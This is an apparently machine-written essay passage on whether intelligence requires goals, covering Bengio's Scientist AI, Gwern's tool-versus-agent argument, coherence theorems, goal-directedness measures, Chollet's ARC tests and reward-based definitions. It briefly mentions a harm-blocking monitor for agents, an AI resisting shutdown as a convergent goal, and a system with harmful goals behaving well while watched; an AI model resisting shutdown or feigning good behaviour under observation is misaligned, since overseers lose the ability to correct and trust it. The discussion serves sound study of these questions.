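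Suppose, for example, that the evidence gives a 40 per cent chance that a lump is a tumour. A program trained with an ordinary scoring rule for predictions does best by answering 40 per cent. If its designers count errors twice as heavily when the lump is a tumour, it does best by answering 0.8/1.4, or about 57 per cent. Bengio and colleagues would say that the second program has a preference, because its answer no longer depends on the evidence alone. The Scientist AI's training is supposed to leave exactly one correct answer to every question, so that the system cannot choose an answer for its effects.

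Bengio and colleagues discuss several ways a predictive system might still acquire a goal. A real neural network only approximates the correct answer, and its errors could be biased in some direction. A prediction can also change what it predicts. If a published forecast affects an election, several different forecasts might each come true once published, and the system would have to choose between them. They suggest asking the system what would happen if its forecast had no influence.

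The simplest way for a user to build an agent from the Scientist AI is to write a short program that asks it what an agent would do to achieve a certain goal, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. Bengio and colleagues propose that another copy of the Scientist AI estimate each answer's probability of causing harm and block the answer if that probability exceeds a threshold, but they say that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties.

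If the Scientist AI works, it would be a good counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires goals of one's own. It would score badly on Legg and Hutter's measure because it would not pursue reward, yet it might contain more knowledge than any person has. But a short program could turn it into an agent, because a system that can reliably predict what a brilliant planner would do already has most of that planner's abilities.

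### Gwern's case for agents

The writer Gwern thinks people will not be content with tool AIs. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two arguments for this, one about economics and one about intelligence.

The economic argument is that people are slow and make mistakes. If human review takes up half the time for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process unless the reviewer is removed. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, the human partner at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Gwern also thinks advice is usually a substitute for what people want. For example, a traveller wants to be at the destination, and directions only help in getting there.

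The more ambitious argument, about intelligence, is that the best agent will do as well as the best tool where acting is useless and better where acting helps. An agent can do whatever a tool can, because it can choose to only answer questions. Gwern adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when to act and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

Acting helps programs learn as well as perform practical tasks. A program that chooses its own training examples can learn from fewer of them. In a medical trial, an adaptive program can assign more patients to the treatments whose effects are hardest to estimate. Neural networks also do better when they can choose which part of an image or sentence to focus on.

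These examples show that it is useful for a program to make choices, but not that it needs a lasting goal in the outside world. Choosing the next example to study is a very limited action, and a program can do it well without having a goal for what happens after training ends. Even trading programs, which are among the more autonomous systems in commercial use, work within tight limits. Many kinds of system are possible between one that only gives advice and one that pursues a goal by any available means.

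Another reply is that language models learn much of what they know by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting. A small component that acts could draw on a large one that predicts. This is a good reply to the claim that tools must be less intelligent than agents, but it hardly affects the economic argument, since the combined system is still an agent.

The economic argument has held up well. Bengio and colleagues made their proposal because the leading AI companies were concentrating on agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about the dangers of AI, says companies build agents because users want them. It also makes the stronger claim that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more "driven", whatever its developers intend.

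Gwern also points out that even Google Maps blurs the line between advising and acting. Drivers follow its directions, so it changes the traffic it predicts. If it sends everyone down the same side street, it can slow traffic across the whole area, even though it has no goal of doing so.

### The coherence argument

If Gwern is right, capable systems will have goals because people will want them to. The *coherence argument* is meant to be more general. Its premise is that an agent with inconsistent preferences will waste resources, and its conclusion is that any sufficiently capable agent will act as if it were maximising a utility function.

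Suppose a trading program prefers copper to tin, tin to zinc, and zinc to copper, and will pay a dollar to swap a bar for one it prefers. It starts with a bar of zinc and $100.

1. A dealer offers tin for the zinc. The program pays a dollar and has $99.
2. The dealer offers copper for the tin. The program pays again and has $98.
3. The dealer offers the original zinc for the copper. The program pays again and has $97.

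It now has the same bar as before and three dollars less. After 33 rounds it has the zinc and $1. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*. An agent that ranks the metals in a definite order can't lose money this way, because the dealer eventually has to offer it a metal it likes less.

Many choices also involve chance. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about agents that can compare any two options, have no circular preferences, and meet two further conditions on how they treat gambles. Every such agent has a utility function and always prefers the gamble with the higher *expected utility*, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. If copper has a utility of 1, tin 0.6 and zinc 0, the agent will prefer tin to a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of copper and otherwise zinc, because the gamble's expected utility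 is only 0.5. It will prefer the gamble if the chance of copper rises to 70 per cent.

The last step of the argument is that humans should not expect to find a money pump that works on an agent much more intelligent than they are, because the agent would have found it first. The agent should therefore look like an expected-utility maximiser, at least to humans. Many people who accept this also think that such a maximiser would be dangerous if its utility function were even slightly wrong.

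The theorem is too weak to support this argument. It assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and not circular, and it does not show what happens to agents that violate its conditions. EJT, then a philosophy fellow at the Center for AI Safety, even claimed that there are no coherence theorems.

The condition that an agent can compare any two options is the easiest to doubt. Suppose someone owns a boat and has no preference between the boat and a certain violin, even if the boat gets a small scratch. They might exchange the boat for the violin, and then the violin for the same boat with a scratch, which is worse than what they had at first. But they can avoid this with a simple rule: never accept anything worse than something you have already given up. They will then lose nothing, although no utility function fits their preferences. (If the violin were exactly as good as both the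 boat and the scratched boat, a scratch would make no difference.)

### The twitching robot

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a more basic objection in 2018. He accepted that a highly capable agent would look like an expected utility maximiser, but denied that anyone could predict its behaviour from this.

Imagine a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. Give it one point at each moment if it makes exactly the twitch that it does in fact make after everything that has happened so far, and no points if it does anything else. Over 1,000 moments the robot collects 1,000 points, and no other behaviour could collect more. It is therefore a perfect maximiser of this utility function. (If the robot could shut itself down by twitching, it might do better to break the pattern once and survive to collect more points. To prevent this, the function can give it nothing for the rest of time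 after its first departure.)

The same construction works for a program that always picks the option labelled A, or for any other behavior, including the trading program's. If a history with exactly those 99 trades scores 1 and every other history scores 0, the program gets the highest possible score by losing $99. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the more ordinary example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They have spent a lot of money to end up where they started, but nobody has exploited them, because they wanted the trip.

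*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's objection to a short argument. All behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximising some utility function does not imply having a goal. This seems clearly correct, and it matters for the debate about danger because a paperclip maximiser has reasons to gather energy and to prevent people from turning it off. A twitching robot has neither reason, although it also maximises expected utility. The usual arguments about convergent instrumental goals assume that the machine is trying to bring about some outcome, so they can't be used to show that it is.

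Shah still thought people would probably build goal-directed systems, for reasons such as those Gwern gives. He also expected a machine with an explicit utility function to behave in a goal-directed way most of the time, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. He based these expectations on facts about people and machines, and argued that no theorem about consistent preferences could replace those facts.

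Restricting what an agent can care about gives the coherence argument more content, because some behaviour then counts as incoherent. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* considers agents that value only the final state. Suppose a robot in a maze can reach either of two exits from any cell. It goes to the north exit from one cell and the south exit from the next. If it cares only about where it ends up, no strict preference between the exits explains both choices, so it must be indifferent or making a mistake.

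But caring only about the final state is very close to having a goal. The restricted argument shows how an agent with a goal should behave, but not why a machine would care about final states. For many AI systems, a fairly good explanation is that engineers reward them for results. A program that runs in circles in a maze will usually get a low score, and training will change it.

### Coherence as a pressure

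Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, accepts that coherence doesn't logically require a goal. She thinks Shah's objection is about what is possible, when people mostly want to know what is likely. Coherence might make some kinds of behaviour much more common even if it rules none out.

She also points out that an observer can describe behaviour as coherent when it isn't. Two couples might be sitting in cars parked in their drives, one happy to sit and talk, the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second couple has a reason to change that, and will probably drive off once they settle the argument. Similarly, a twitching creature may have real preferences that the twitching doesn't serve. If it can notice this and do something about it, it will stop twitching, even though the twitching fits some utility function.

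Grace's more realistic example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then saves a dollar by agreeing to go only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for evenings, which the $5 membership already covered. The program has a reason to correct itself if it in fact prefers its owner to have more money and has weighed this preference inconsistently across these decisions, though someone could say instead that it just likes agreeing to things.

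Pressure to become consistent could also come from outside, since the program's makers would want to correct it and more consistent programs might drive it out of the market. Grace thinks such corrections usually produce something similar to the original but less wasteful. A program that inconsistently values a red ball at between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a figure such as twelve. It is unlikely to acquire a very different goal, such as completing one elaborate sequence of trades. Because the corrected program no longer works against itself, it will have more effect on the world, which makes it more goal-directed in the ordinary sense.

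This is plausible for systems that already have something like preferences, but Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is. After hundreds of thousands of years, people still make choices that fit no utility function, as in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. The argument doesn't obviously apply to a system without preferences, although its owner's preferences may have a similar effect. For example, an owner who wouldn't pay $13 for a ball will want to correct a program that pays $15 for one on Tuesdays. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also separates the logical question from the question of what coherent creatures tend to be like.

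Grace's argument therefore depends on whether the system already has goals. It gives a reason to expect a machine with confused goals to acquire clearer ones, but much less reason to expect a Scientist AI to acquire any goals.

### Three tests for goals

Shah's construction works because the utility function can simply copy the behaviour. Attributing a goal is informative only if the attribution could be wrong, and three groups of researchers have proposed tests that such an attribution could fail.

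Orseau and colleagues compare "agent" and "device" explanations of a system, and give complicated explanations less weight from the start. In the general version, each extra bit needed to describe a device or a goal halves its starting weight. A goal that lists every twitch a robot makes is about as long as a description of the twitching, so calling the robot an agent gains nothing. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as short as "keep the room near this temperature". The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, clearly counts as an agent by this measure. It can play well by reacting to the board without any search, but a mechanical description of it is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

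The method can identify an agent even when it acts inefficiently. In the experiments with coloured balloons, a triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The odds still favoured an agent by about 98,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach by any simple reaction. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, an observer who allowed for changes of goal strongly favoured an agent, while one who assumed a single fixed goal would have favoured a device. Random movement fitted both explanations badly, but the odds favoured a device by about 12 to 1.

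In 2023 Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a causal test of whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose an installer wires a thermostat backwards, so that it cools the room when it switches on. It will still switch on at 17 degrees and stay on as the room gets colder, so it fails the test. A person trying to keep warm would soon notice and switch it off. The twitching robot also fails, because it would make the same twitches whatever their effects.

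The test fits the ordinary idea that an agent does things because of their results, but whoever applies it must decide what counts as part of the system. If an engineer swaps the left and right motors of the maze robot that uses a table of moves, the robot will go wrong. But if the engineer can then write a new table, the engineer and the robot together will adapt. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) note two other drawbacks in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Someone has to label by hand which variables describe mechanisms and which describe events, and the test gives only a yes-or-no answer.

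MacDermott and colleagues wanted to measure how goal-directed a system is, rather than only whether it has goals. Following Dennett, they ask how much better an observer can predict the system's behavior by assuming that it is pursuing a certain goal. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row, with cheese either to its left or to its right, and moves left or right.

The observer doesn't assume that the mouse is perfect. For each possible level of success, the observer considers the most random behaviour that would achieve it, in order to assume nothing about the mouse except its goal and its skill. With only two actions, this means that the mouse goes towards the cheese with some probability *q*, whichever side the cheese is on. The observer uses the *q* that predicts best, and compares the predictions with those of someone who always says 50 per cent:

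Score = average of log₂(probability that the observer gave to the mouse's action) − log₂(1/2)

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best *q* is then 0.9. The logarithm is log₂ 0.9, or −0.152, when the mouse goes towards the cheese, and log₂ 0.1, or −3.322, when it goes the other way. The average is 0.9 × (−0.152) + 0.1 × (−3.322) = −0.469. Guessing gives −1, so the mouse's score is −0.469 + 1, or about 0.53 bits.

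| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 |

In the last row, the mouse that nearly always avoids the cheese scores the same as one that nearly always approaches it, because the two are equally predictable. MacDermott and colleagues mention that anyone who dislikes this can give a negative score to behaviour that does worse than chance.

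The measure has some sensible properties. Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, and a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. The scores of separate decisions add up, so ten choices like the mouse's would give 5.3 bits, and a high score may just mean that the task was long.

A goal scores lower when it is easier to reach. In one experiment the agent had to reach a target area beside a cliff, and MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area from one square to four. The score for the stated goal fell because more ways of behaving would have reached it. But the score stayed high when they used a neural network to find the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so it behaved as if only those squares were its goal.

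### The limits of the tests

Shah's problem returns if the observer measures the wrong things. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every system with a fixed response to each situation gets the maximum score if the "goal" can be about its own actions, so it would be pointless to measure whether a language model is directed at producing the text it produces. The observer has to name an outcome beyond the system's actions, and if the system is pursuing something the observer didn't think of, the score may be misleadingly low.

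A low score may also mean that the system is bad at the task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main weaknesses of judging goals by behaviour. A mouse with no sense of smell might want the cheese badly and still score zero. Arghal and colleagues also warn that a system with harmful goals could behave well as long as that suited it.

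These scores also can't reliably separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it will appear at least as directed at the earlier outcome as at the later one. Suppose a robot's goal is a tidy office next week, and it can influence next week only through the state of the office tomorrow. It will then look as though its goal is a tidy office tomorrow. An observer can see this without waiting a week, but may not be able to tell whether tomorrow's tidy office is an instrumental goal or a final one.

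The scores also depend on which situations the observer sees. Two nearly identical robots can get very different scores if their first moves take them into different parts of a maze. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might help distinguish a real goal from one that happens to fit the observed behavior.

Observing a system in one set of situations can't show whether it represents a goal. In an unchanging maze, the planner gets the same score as the robot with the table of moves, and an observer has to look inside to tell them apart. It is much harder to know what to look for inside a large neural network, and MacDermott and colleagues described the methods for looking as still at an early stage. Arghal and colleagues have since tried to combine the two approaches by testing how a language model moves through a grid and looking for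 a map and a plan in its internal activity.

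## Definitions by learning, reward and prediction, from 2019

A chess program can score highly on tests of goal-directedness, but many people would hesitate to call it intelligent because it can only play chess. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, based a definition of intelligence on this concern. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because engineers can produce it by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training data.

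One way to give a program skill is to build in knowledge. If an engineer solves a puzzle from an IQ test and writes the solution as a program, the program is, in Chollet's view, no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. The other way is to supply more data. A program could store responses to a huge number of situations in a video game and, in each new situation, use the response stored for the most similar one. With enough examples it would play superbly, but it would fail if someone changed the game. Chollet gives the real example of OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Within days, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it, and it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

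We can reasonably infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have learned it with abilities that work for other things too. Chollet argues that this inference fails for a machine that acquired the skill in some other way.

### Efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Each task contributes an amount to the system's score, and the score is the average of these amounts:

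value × skill × difficulty of generalisation ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

- The *scope* is the set of tasks over which the average runs. Whoever uses the measure chooses it, and also chooses the *value* of each task.
- *Skill* is how well the system performs once it has finished learning.
- *Prior knowledge* is the share of the task's solution that the system contained at the start. It runs from 0 to 1.
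- *Experience* is the relevant and new information that the system receives while learning, relative to the length of the solution. If a slow learner needs to see the same thing ten times, all ten count.
- *Difficulty of generalisation* is the share of the solution that would still be missing from the initial system together with the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. It also runs from 0 to 1.

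Suppose two programs learn the same board game and end up equally good at it, so a test of skill could not distinguish them. The game has a value of 1 and a difficulty of 0.6, and both programs start with prior knowledge of 0.2 and reach a skill of 1. The first program learns quickly, with experience of 0.4, so it scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1. The second needs many repetitions, with experience of 1.0, so it scores 0.6/(0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5. If an engineer gave a third program a complete winning strategy, its prior knowledge would be 1 and the difficulty 0, so it would score 0.

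The difficulty term is the least obvious. Chollet illustrates it with a program that has seen two labelled numbers, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". If −0.1 then turns out to be true, this rule fails, while a longer program that stored both examples and copied the nearer one would succeed. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future takes extra information, which the shortest account of the past throws away. This is an interesting contrast with universal intelligence, which favours agents that assume simple explanations. (The example shows only that the shortest rule can fail. Storing everything can fail too.)

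Like universal intelligence, the measure depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Chollet thought quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical, and recommended comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge.

Like Wang's definition, the formula rates the maze planner about as low as the robot with a table of moves, here because the planner has nothing left to learn about mazes. Chollet accepts this kind of result. In his terms, both robots are *skill programs*, and the intelligence belongs to whatever produced them.

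### Goals inside the tasks

Chollet's short definition doesn't mention goals, but every task in his framework has a scoring function that measures how good each response is, and "skill" would have no meaning without one. He writes that he implicitly assumes the system's "goal" is to generate highly skilled programs, and that he does not try to model why it should pursue that goal.

Goals are therefore part of the definition again, but they are the evaluator's goals, and the formula doesn't require the learner to represent them. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as success in many environments, whereas Chollet divides success by the information needed to achieve it and treats the result as a property of the learning process.

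Chollet also argues that no one can measure intelligence without choosing a scope, and he prefers human tasks. He argues that human thinking is much more specialised than it feels. People are close to perfect at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than the very crude rule of always going to the farthest remaining point, even though only the goal has changed. People therefore plan better for some goals than for others, which somewhat complicates the view of intelligence as an all-purpose tool.

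### The ARC tests

Chollet published a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), along with the definition. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In one task, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. The test-taker must work out the rule and draw the correct output for a new grid, with three attempts. The tasks are all different and are meant to rely only on knowledge that people have from infancy about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry.

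The ARC Prize foundation now runs the tests. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, still uses the grids. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it has 120 fully private tasks for competitions and another 120 used to test commercial models, with some risk of leakage. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. This goes part of the way towards testing the ability Weinbaum and Veitas wanted to capture, which is to form a problem instead of receiving one, although each game's designers still set its goal.

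Scores on the third version rose fast. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's model and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's. By 24 July 2026 the record was 30.2 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, with 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5 per cent on the original test.

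These scores depend heavily on the software around the model. In the standard setup, only the notes the model writes carry over between moves. Another setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The standard scores for the last three models in this table come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, highest listed score |
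|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an earlier model, which solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. In Chollet's framework this is not cheating, because the score is for the whole system, including its memory.

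The result that bears most directly on the definition is about experience. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level as the human baseline. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra beat this baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used about half as many actions on average. (Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so the details deserve some caution.)

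In another setup, the same model could run code while it played a maze-like game with guards. It wrote a planner to solve the maze, then other programs to handle combat and moving patrols. This closely resembles Chollet's picture of an intelligent system that produces skill programs.

But counting actions leaves out what the model knew before the game began. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more prior knowledge than it assumes, and a model trained on enormous amounts of text certainly has more. Prior knowledge counts in his formula only if it helps to solve the task. Most of what a model has read is probably irrelevant to an unfamiliar game, but general skills such as programming are clearly relevant, and nobody knows how large the formula's term for prior knowledge should be. GPT-6 Astra's score shows that it turns experience within a game into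 skill more efficiently than most people do, but doesn't measure the model's intelligence in Chollet's sense.

Some smaller systems give a better idea of how much prior knowledge is needed. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a much larger system that runs on limited hardware without internet access. It scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. The system learns each game by trying short series of moves and recording confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files, while the model itself does not change. Frieder credits the result to many design choices together.

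ARC Prize does not consider a top score proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and goals. Faisal says the next version of the benchmark, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

### Reward is enough

Chollet wanted researchers to aim directly at efficient learning. In *Reward is Enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed nearly the opposite, that researchers don't need to aim at any particular ability. They suggested that every ability associated with intelligence can be understood as helping an agent maximise reward in its environment, and that this may hold for many simple rewards. One of the four authors, Richard Sutton, helped found *reinforcement learning*, the field that trains agents by reward.

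Their best-known example is a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. It needs perception to identify good nuts, motor control to collect them, planning to decide where to bury them, memory to find them again, and some social intelligence to mislead other squirrels about where they are. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would similarly benefit from understanding language, because conversations help it predict mess, and from persuading children to make less mess.

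If this is right, a simple goal can produce a rich intelligence, which supports part of the orthogonality thesis. But the richness comes from the environment. If the same squirrel were kept in a box with a lever that always delivered a nut, it would only need to learn to press the lever to satisfy its hunger. Pursuing a goal demands much intelligence only when the goal is hard to achieve and the world is one where many different abilities help. Silver and colleagues would agree, since they specify a rich environment.

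The squirrel is also a thought experiment. Real squirrels fear hawks and look for mates, and they are born with brains that evolution shaped over millions of years. Their abilities are therefore poor evidence that hunger alone could produce the same abilities within one lifetime.

The phrase "can be understood as" is also a problem, because even Rohin Shah's twitching robot maximises a reward if someone invents one for exactly those twitches. The hypothesis is substantial only if the reward is simple and fixed in advance. It then implies that a good enough learner, given just that reward, will acquire the abilities.

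A reward can define success without helping a learner achieve it. Suppose a robot gets a reward only if it makes 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time. There are 4^20 possible sequences, or about a trillion, and until the robot hits the right one, it gets no information about which choices were good. Trial and error will probably never find the right sequence. Lehman and Stanley's deceptive mazes are worse, because there the signal leads the search the wrong way.

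In 2022 Peter Vamplew and colleagues objected to using a single number as the reward. People and animals have several needs, and combining these into one reward requires fixing the trade-offs between them beforehand. An agent that keeps the needs separate can change the balance when circumstances change. This seems a good reason to design agents this way, though it doesn't show that a single reward could never produce an agent with the same flexibility.

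The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from games. Earlier Go programs treated the shapes of stones, local tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaGo aimed only to win, and acquired all of these abilities together. The first version also learned from human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero started from random play and became stronger. OpenAI Five is evidence against it, since years of pursuing one reward produced a skill that broke down easily. Silver and colleagues could reply that Dota 2 is not a rich enough environment, and they may be right. But if every failure can be blamed on the environment or the learner, the hypothesis is very hard to test.

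The two proposals may be more compatible than they look. In a world that keeps changing, an agent that learns new tasks quickly will collect more reward, so maximising reward might produce the learning efficiency that Chollet measures.

### What a reward can express

Sutton had earlier proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal, the reward. The hypothesis is about goals, not abilities. If it is false, some goals fall outside any theory that defines intelligence by reward.

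In 2021 David Abel and colleagues proved that it is false for one common kind of reward. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current situation and action, and not on what happened earlier. Suppose a robot travels back and forth between two stations, A and B, and at each one it flashes a red or green light. Its owner is happy with either colour as long as it is the same at both stations. There are four policies:

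| Flash at A | Flash at B | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | Yes |
| Green | Green | Yes |
| Red | Green | No |
| Green | Red | No |

A Markov reward consists of four numbers, one for each colour at each station. The two acceptable policies use each number once between them, as do the two unacceptable ones, so both pairs earn the same total. If the acceptable policies earn 10 each per round trip, the unacceptable ones earn 20 between them, and at least one must earn 10 or more. No choice of numbers can therefore make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones.

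This case is easy to fix by having the robot remember its last flash. That memory becomes part of its situation, so the owner can reward it for repeating the colour. What a reward can express therefore depends on how the situation is described. This limit doesn't affect universal intelligence, because Legg and Hutter let rewards depend on the whole history. Abel and colleagues also found an efficient procedure that either constructs a suitable Markov reward or shows that none exists.

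Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out in 2023 exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treated a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over them, and found five conditions. The first four are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The fifth is that adding the same first step to two futures may shrink the difference between them but may not reverse which is better. Preferences can be expressed by a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, if and only if they meet all five conditions.

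The owner of the flashing robot breaks the fifth condition, because the owner wants each flash to be the same color as the last. Other goals break earlier conditions. Someone who wants a kitchen robot to accept no risk of hurting a child, however clean the kitchen would be, has a preference that no ordinary reward can express. A large penalty comes close, but there will always be a risk small enough to be worth taking. The person who can't rank a boat against a violin breaks the first condition, which requires every pair of options to be comparable.

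Many goals meet the conditions or nearly do, so the hypothesis remains a useful assumption for engineers. But the claim that it covers everything people mean by goals is no more secure than the view that all reasonable preferences fit a utility function.

### Prediction and benefit

A third approach defines intelligence by prediction. In 2004 the engineer Jeff Hawkins argued that prediction is the main function of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and the foundation of intelligence. One attraction of this definition is that an observer can score predictions for accuracy without knowing the predictor's goals. Bengio's Scientist AI would be extremely intelligent by this standard, although it is meant to have no goals of its own.

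However, someone has to decide which predictions matter. A system could be very good at forecasting only the exact positions of dust grains. Silver and colleagues suggest that the world may be too complex to model in full without the focus that goals provide. AI systems that learn from a fixed set of text or images avoid this problem, but only because people have already chosen what goes into the set.

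Chen compares six definitions of intelligence: performance on IQ tests, complex problem solving, maximising reward, adaptation to an environment, efficient learning, and prediction. He wants a definition under which "more intelligent" means the same thing for people and machines. This rules out, for example, defining intelligence as making the best use of memory, because "memory" means different things in a person and a computer. Chen also distrusts definitions that rely on words like "broad" and "complex", which anyone can interpret as they like. This objection seems to apply to Goertzel's "complex goals in complex environments".

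Chen rates prediction highest of the six definitions. He thinks it explains a great deal and is practical to test, but doesn't explain how predictions relate to behaviour and its benefits. If two people forecast a flood equally accurately but only one moves their car, most people would call the other foolish. Chen's own definition therefore adds the ability to benefit from predictions, which he calls *gainability*.

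"Benefit" looks very much like another word for a goal. Something benefits a system only if it makes things better by some standard. The driver benefits from moving the car because the driver wants it dry. Legg and Hutter likewise inferred a goal from the word "profit" in Dearborn's definition.

A system can benefit from something without representing a goal, as a plant benefits from water. Read this way, Chen's definition doesn't specify what an intelligent system must contain. But it still needs a standard of benefit to replace the system's wishes, such as survival, and that standard is harder to apply to a machine. A weather program's forecasts benefit farmers and airlines but not the program. The standard is the designer's goal if benefits to users count, but if only benefits to the program count, the program has no gainability.

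### Comparing the definitions

The table roughly compares the definitions by Carnap's criteria. It includes "reward maximisation" because Chen treats it as a definition, although Silver and colleagues were mainly explaining where abilities come from.

| Definition | Similarity to ordinary use | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in many environments | Good, but huge lookup tables count | High, given a reference machine | Many theorems, few practical tests | Fairly simple | Reward |
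| Efficient learning | Good for quick learners, poor for experts | High, given a scope | Led to the ARC tests | Complicated | Score on each task |
| Reward maximisation | Fair | Depends on the reward and environment | Guides research on learning agents | Very simple | Reward |
| Prediction | Fair, but ignores foolish behaviour | High, given a list of things to predict | Easy to test | Very simple | Accuracy |
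| Prediction and benefit | Good | Lower, because "benefit" is vague | Too early to tell | Fairly simple | Benefit |

No definition is best on every criterion, and all of them require a standard of success that someone has to supply. Accuracy is the only standard that doesn't depend on what anyone wants, though someone still has to choose the questions used to measure it.

The word "intelligence" may cover more than one concept. Chen describes how Carnap reached the same conclusion about "probability". Carnap thought people used that word for two different things, how strongly evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run, and that no broader concept included both. An experienced surgeon and a bright child who has never held a scalpel are both intelligent, but success is a better measure of the surgeon's intelligence, and efficient learning is a better measure of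 the child's.

Interviewed by Arnold (2026) in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, the philosopher Tim Crane says intelligence is an evaluative concept, like being moral or rational, so it has no hidden nature for researchers to discover. What counts as thinking intelligently depends on the context, and someone may be poor at mathematics but very good at understanding other people. Crane calls identifying intelligence with IQ tests a "narrow stipulation". He concludes that no single scale could rank people, machines and animals, and therefore that there is no such thing as superintelligence.

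Crane is probably right that there is no single natural scale for intelligence. Chollet partly agrees, and compares intelligence to physical fitness, which nobody can reduce to one factor and which matters only for some range of activities. But an evaluative concept can still allow comparisons. Doctors can say that one patient is healthier than another without a complete ranking of everyone. Carnap would not have minded a stipulated definition if it was useful and nobody mistook it for a discovery.

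The conclusion about superintelligence doesn't follow. A machine much better than every person at mathematics, planning, persuasion and nearly everything else would be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense under any reasonable weighting of the fields, so nobody would have to agree on a scale. A scale matters more when one system is better at some things and worse at others, and then Crane's advice to ask about particular abilities seems sensible.

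## Language models that achieve goals, 2022 to 2026

Developers first train a language model by scoring only how accurately it predicts text. The score doesn't depend on what anyone wants or refer to any outcome in the world. Yet people now give these models goals, such as fixing a program or proving a theorem, and the models often achieve them.

### How a text predictor can act towards a goal

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. During *pretraining*, developers run the model on a very large body of text and adjust its *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. The penalty for each token is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability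 of 1/2 and 3 bits for a probability of 1/8.

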